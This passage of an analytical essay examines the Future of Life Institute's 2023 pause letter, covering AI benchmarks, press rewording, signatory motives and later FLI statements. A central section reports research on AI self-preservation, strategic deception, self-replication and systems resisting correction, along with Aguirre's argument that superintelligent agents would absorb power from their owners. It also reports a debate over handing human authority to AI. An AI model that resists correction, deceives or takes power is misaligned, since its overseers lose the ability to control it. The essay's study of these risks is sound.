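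ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of how models cope with something unfamiliar. It puts them in small game-like worlds without instructions, and they have to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79 percent on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Melanie Mitchell was finishing a paper on a predecessor of this test the week the letter came out.

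The results in mathematics are more striking. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved using AI in November 2026. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the work of multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to the power 9/4. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Mitchell's complaint about experiments that nobody could repeat doesn't apply here, since any competent mathematician can check a proof.

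Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said this did not surprise him. These systems can do a good deal that the cleverest people could not, which is a large part of "outsmart". But proving a theorem involves no opponent, so the results are little evidence of whether the systems could beat people who were actively trying to stop them.

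Whether AI systems are minds remains open. The case for calling them minds is much stronger than it was in 2023 if a mind is something that reasons, plans and solves new problems. But if a mind must have experiences, a score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't help answer the question, because there is no agreed way to infer experience from performance. Mitchell was certain that GPT-4 was not sentient, but her judgement covered only that model. Losing control doesn't depend on the answer, since a system that planned well and resisted correction would be dangerous even if it felt nothing. The answer does matter for succession, because people who would welcome AI successors usually imagine them as conscious.

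### Losing control, or giving it away

The experimental evidence that machines would resist control is much weaker than the evidence that they are clever. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight worrying properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the danger is unlikely. Most of the limitations came from artificial experiments, which may not predict how a system behaves in ordinary use. The two studies of whether models can copy themselves without help had conflicting results, so "outnumber" still depends on people choosing to run the copies. Three of the six authors are affiliated with FLI, which makes the cautious verdict more believable. But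 the paper covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and it leaves out "passive" loss of control, in which people hand decisions over and can no longer follow them.

That passive route became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. Mills reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once cars drive more safely than people, insisting on human drivers will cause deaths, and that the same will hold for medicine and preventing disasters. Mills relied on unnamed people for the employees' views, but also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decided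 worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he did not address his earlier remarks.

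His distinction is real, because a car that drives itself doesn't set the speed limit, but it blurs as the tasks add up. An official who approves a thousand machine recommendations a day without understanding any of them isn't really governing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the letter, fears something like this. Castro reports that he told an interviewer people may no longer understand finance, politics or science within five to twenty years. Amodei also complained that rivals talk about human control while building much the same products. He has a point, but it applies to Anthropic too. The Straits Times reports that Claude was writing over 90 percent of the company's code by September. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because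 AI does some of the research. Amodei wants people to supervise recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, because otherwise it could advance beyond their control.

FLI wrote the fourth question as if "no" were the only possible answer. The executives still say "no" in public, but the argument Mills describes is a serious case for a partial "yes", and more people may die under a "no" if machines make better medical decisions. Anyone who wants to keep control has to explain why it would be worth those deaths. Amodei argues that self-determination matters more than efficiency, which is also the usual argument for democracy over a competent dictator.

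Aguirre doubts that people would get to choose how much control to hand over. In *Control Inversion*, which the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025, he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their builders. He compares their owner to a chief executive who runs at a fiftieth of the speed of everyone else in the company. The staff do about a year's work in each of the executive's weeks, so any instruction is out of date before the executive has finished giving it. This can go wrong even if the staff are loyal. The executive could hire fast assistants to watch the others, as some researchers propose doing with trusted AI systems, but would then have to trust the assistants.

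## How the passage was quoted, and what signing it meant

The dispute over the third and fourth questions depends on small words such as "minds" and "might". Many people never saw the original wording on FLI's website because they heard about the letter from journalists, who had often rephrased it. Nine reports from the letter's first week in the news show how the wording changed, but they are far too few to describe the press in general.

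### Nine news reports

Three of the nine printed all four questions. Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023), in *Time*, also quotes the next sentence, about unelected tech leaders, so readers can see what the questions led up to. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* prints them in British spelling. Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) sorts them under two labels, with propaganda under "On misinformation" and the other three under "On replacing humans". The second label makes losing a job and losing control of civilization look like stages of one process, an idea FLI hinted at by the order of its questions but never claimed.

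BBC News' *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* quotes only the third question. The BBC introduced it with "More speculatively" and put "sic" after "obsolete" to show that the odd verb was FLI's.

The other five quote none of the four questions in full. Two are Reuters stories. The first, which the Utah news site KSL ran as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, instead quotes FLI's bolded condition for building powerful AI. The second, published two days later, quotes only three words of the passage, "propaganda and untruth". The remaining three, from Fortune, NPR and Marketplace, mostly paraphrase.

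The most common change was to turn a question into a warning. The BBC did this with the first two questions, telling readers that AIs could flood information channels with misinformation and replace jobs. It shortened "all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones" to "jobs", which is much easier to defend, since nobody doubts that automation replaces some of them. It also dropped the "we", so FLI's question about what people should choose to do became a statement about what machines might do to them. Reuters arguably improved on the original by writing that AI tools "could be used to" flood the internet, which implies that somebody is using them.

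Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023) merges the last two questions into a warning that "these 'non-human minds'" might eventually outsmart us and so risk the loss of control of our civilization. "These" refers to the systems that laboratories were already racing to train. FLI had asked whether anyone *should* develop nonhuman minds, so Marketplace stated outright what FLI had only presupposed. It also made loss of control a result of being outsmarted, a step for which Tegmark relied on Turing. The interviewer asked the programme's guest, Emily Bender, about the idea that AI could "turn evil". FLI never suggested that, so Bender was partly rebutting a cruder argument than FLI's.

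Kahn (2023), in Fortune's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, paraphrased the end of the passage as a concern about "superintelligence". That word appears in FLI's text only in a footnote, as the title of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. NPR's story, carried by the Boston station GBH as *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), opens with the question of whether companies are moving too fast with technology that "could one day outsmart humans". The next sentence calls this the signatories' "conclusion". But the story later explains that some signatories weren't worried about superhuman AI at all.

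None of the nine turned the third question into a definite prediction. The BBC and Marketplace kept "might eventually", and NPR used "could one day". Journalists also added hedges to the first two questions, which had none, which suggests they read those questions as warnings rather than as questions about what people should do.

The reporters reasonably treated the letter's questions as statements, since people who hear a rhetorical question are supposed to supply the statement themselves. Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the letter, gave the BBC much the same list as statements, about risks to democracy from disinformation, to employment and eventually to "human control over our civilization". A year later Aguirre (2024), looking back on FLI's behalf in *The Pause Letter*, wrote of "massive risks", among them an explosion of misinformation.

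In 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders also presented the questions as a warning. His statement on X, reprinted in Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026), quotes all four word for word but introduces them with "warning that". Sanders then asked whether there had since been a pause, a treaty or a serious discussion in Congress, and answered "No" each time. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, on his Senate website, quotes the letter's demand for a pause and again cites "more than 1,000 AI experts, including Elon Musk".

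### Musk's name

Editors put Musk in six of the nine headlines. None of the reports credits the questions to him alone, but someone who saw only the Axios headline, with its "key lines from Elon Musk, others' call", could easily think he had written them. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

Musk did have ties to FLI. The BBC reported that FLI listed him as an external adviser, and his foundation gave it money. Reuters first called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor and later corrected this to "a major donor". These ties are a good reason to ask about his influence on FLI, but they don't mean he wrote the letter.

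Musk's fame brought the letter attention and gave critics an easy reply. Shiri Dori-Hacohen told Reuters it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign, since misinformation had reportedly increased on Twitter after he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for data, which she said had already affected her lab's work. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told NPR that a pause was a good idea but that Musk's signature was "deeply hypocritical", given how hard Tesla had fought against accountability for its self-driving cars. Less than four months after the letter came out, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

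All this is a reason to doubt Musk's sincerity, but it doesn't justify letting machines flood information channels with propaganda. If Dori-Hacohen is right about Twitter, the letter's first question is more pressing.

### What the signatories agreed to

On a literal reading, the signatories agreed only that "we must ask ourselves" the four questions. A person can sign that while thinking the answer to one of them is "yes", or that one of them is silly. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent", and that this was fine.

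Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who wrote *Why They're Worried* for an MIT course in spring 2023, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory at MIT, hoping people would open mail from a colleague. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest through online forms.

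Struckman and Kupiec report that almost none of their respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and that a large majority did not, in one respondent's words, "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

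Vardi signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. FLI's line about unelected tech leaders makes a similar point, and may be one of the few he agreed with. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told Struckman and Kupiec, and he wanted to address present dangers, such as more convincing phishing emails. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), worried about propagandists, a concern that closely matches FLI's first question. James Koppel, a programmer, worried most about threats to humanity's existence, and thought the aim was to get as many people as possible on board "with some common ground".

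Koppel's remark helps explain why the passage has four questions. Someone who feared only propaganda could sign it alongside someone who feared only superintelligence. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people were worried about any one risk.

The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that it is biased. About three quarters of the people they emailed did not reply. Those who did had signed early, many after a personal approach from FLI, and may have differed from the thousands who added their names online later. A member of the public who signed unprompted might well have taken the apocalyptic parts more seriously than a professor doing FLI a favour. The study therefore shows that a signature didn't necessarily mean agreement, but it can't show how many signatories agreed with the letter.

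Shani Murray's article for the University of California quotes the third question and reports the views of Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at UC Irvine who signed the letter on the first day. Baldi doubted that anyone could implement a pause worldwide, but thought the letter would raise awareness even without one.

### Marcus's defence

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long criticised language models as unreliable, was probably the letter's best advocate among people who disliked parts of it. He told Reuters that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he argued that people should judge the letter by its contents, not its sponsor. He thought the real news was that people who were "not natural allies" had signed it together, such as himself and Yoshua Bengio, whom he had debated heatedly in public in 2019.

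Marcus did not think language models were close to matching human intelligence in general. NPR reported that he told readers of his blog he was more worried about "mediocre AI" in wide use, including by criminals and terrorists who want to trick people. So he could sign because of the first question even though he thought the third was premature. He conceded that the letter had some "hypey-ness", but he didn't think this weakened the case for reining in systems that companies were releasing at unprecedented scale.

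The point about unlikely allies is good. If people who disagree about how clever the machines are still agree that companies should slow down, the case for caution can't depend entirely on machines outsmarting anyone. But Marcus was defending the request more than FLI's reasons for it, and the critics mostly attacked those reasons.

Marcus complained, less fairly, that most critics had offered no alternative. Kapoor and Narayanan had proposed product safety and consumer protection law, and Johanna Björklund, a Swedish AI researcher, told Reuters that she wanted tougher transparency requirements. Marcus also asked in exasperation whether anybody had read the letter, a question that could fairly be put to the signatories too.

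### How many people signed

The published totals of signatories are inconsistent. Computing counted 1,125 when its article appeared, and Reuters counted more than 1,800 by Friday 31 March. A PDF that the Future of Life Institute created on 5 May gives 27,565. Struckman and Kupiec, writing at about the same time, put the number at "over 50,000". In August 2026 the letter's page gave 31,810.

The drop from 50,000 to 31,810 means that somebody removed names or counted them differently. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came closest to explaining it in the FAQ, where it wrote that people had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that some had maliciously added false names. The name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefly appeared on the list, according to Perrigo, and *Time* could not verify every signature. FLI then tightened its checks and vouched for the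 names at the top of the list.

The most likely explanation is that the 50,000 included everyone who had filled in the form, while the lower totals include only names that passed some check. This is a guess, and Struckman and Kupiec may have picked up a wrong figure. By FLI's count, about 87 percent of the signatures it had in August 2026 had been added by early May 2023, so few people have signed since the initial publicity.

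The signatories included people from outside AI, though Sanders described more than a thousand of them as "AI experts". The names that the Future of Life Institute selected for its PDF as the "most prominent" include Bengio and Russell, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu, a children's author and a professor of molecular evolution. An economist's opinion on automating jobs is arguably worth more than a programmer's, but it is much less clear what a chemical engineer's signature adds to the question about nonhuman minds.

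### From questions to demands

In its Statement on Superintelligence, which it dates to 22 September 2025, the Future of Life Institute calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" rather than asking questions as the 2023 letter did. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

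This repeats the third question and supplies the expected answer. It replaces "nonhuman minds" with "superintelligence", which avoids the argument about whether a machine can have a mind. Instead of a six-month pause, it calls for a ban that would last until the conditions were met. In 2023, FLI wrote that developers should build powerful AI only once "we" were confident about the effects, but left "we" vague. In 2025 it specified that scientists and the public have to be convinced. It did not specify how to measure a broad consensus or strong buy-in, so a government that adopted the text would have to decide that itself.

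The 2025 statement had 134,015 signatories on FLI's page, more than four times as many as the pause letter, even though a demand is harder to sign than a question. Vardi could sign the pause letter, which he mostly disagreed with, because it asked for a short pause and raised many different worries. Someone who fears only propaganda or "mediocre AI" gets little from a ban on superintelligence, because it would leave existing chatbots alone. The 2025 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had not signed in 2023, as well as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Prince Harry. The totals are a poor measure of how opinion changed, because the public had heard much more about AI by then and FLI had a larger following, but the blunter wording clearly didn't put people off.

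The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is closer to the second question. The summary by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes two paths. One is to "replace humans in ever more roles" and concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions". On the better path, trustworthy AI "amplifies human potential". FLI attributes the demand to "a broad coalition".

"Replace", the last of the four verbs from 2023, has a different meaning in the declaration's summary. In the pause letter, nonhuman minds might replace *us*, possibly as a species. In the summary, companies racing to deploy AI replace people in particular roles, which is already happening to some extent and which labour economists can measure. Making companies the subject of the verb also partly answers the objection from Bender, Gebru and their co-authors that talk of digital minds hides the people responsible. The declaration's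 "unaccountable institutions" closely resemble the letter's "unelected tech leaders". The declaration's choice between two paths works much like a rhetorical question, since hardly anyone would choose the first path as FLI describes it.
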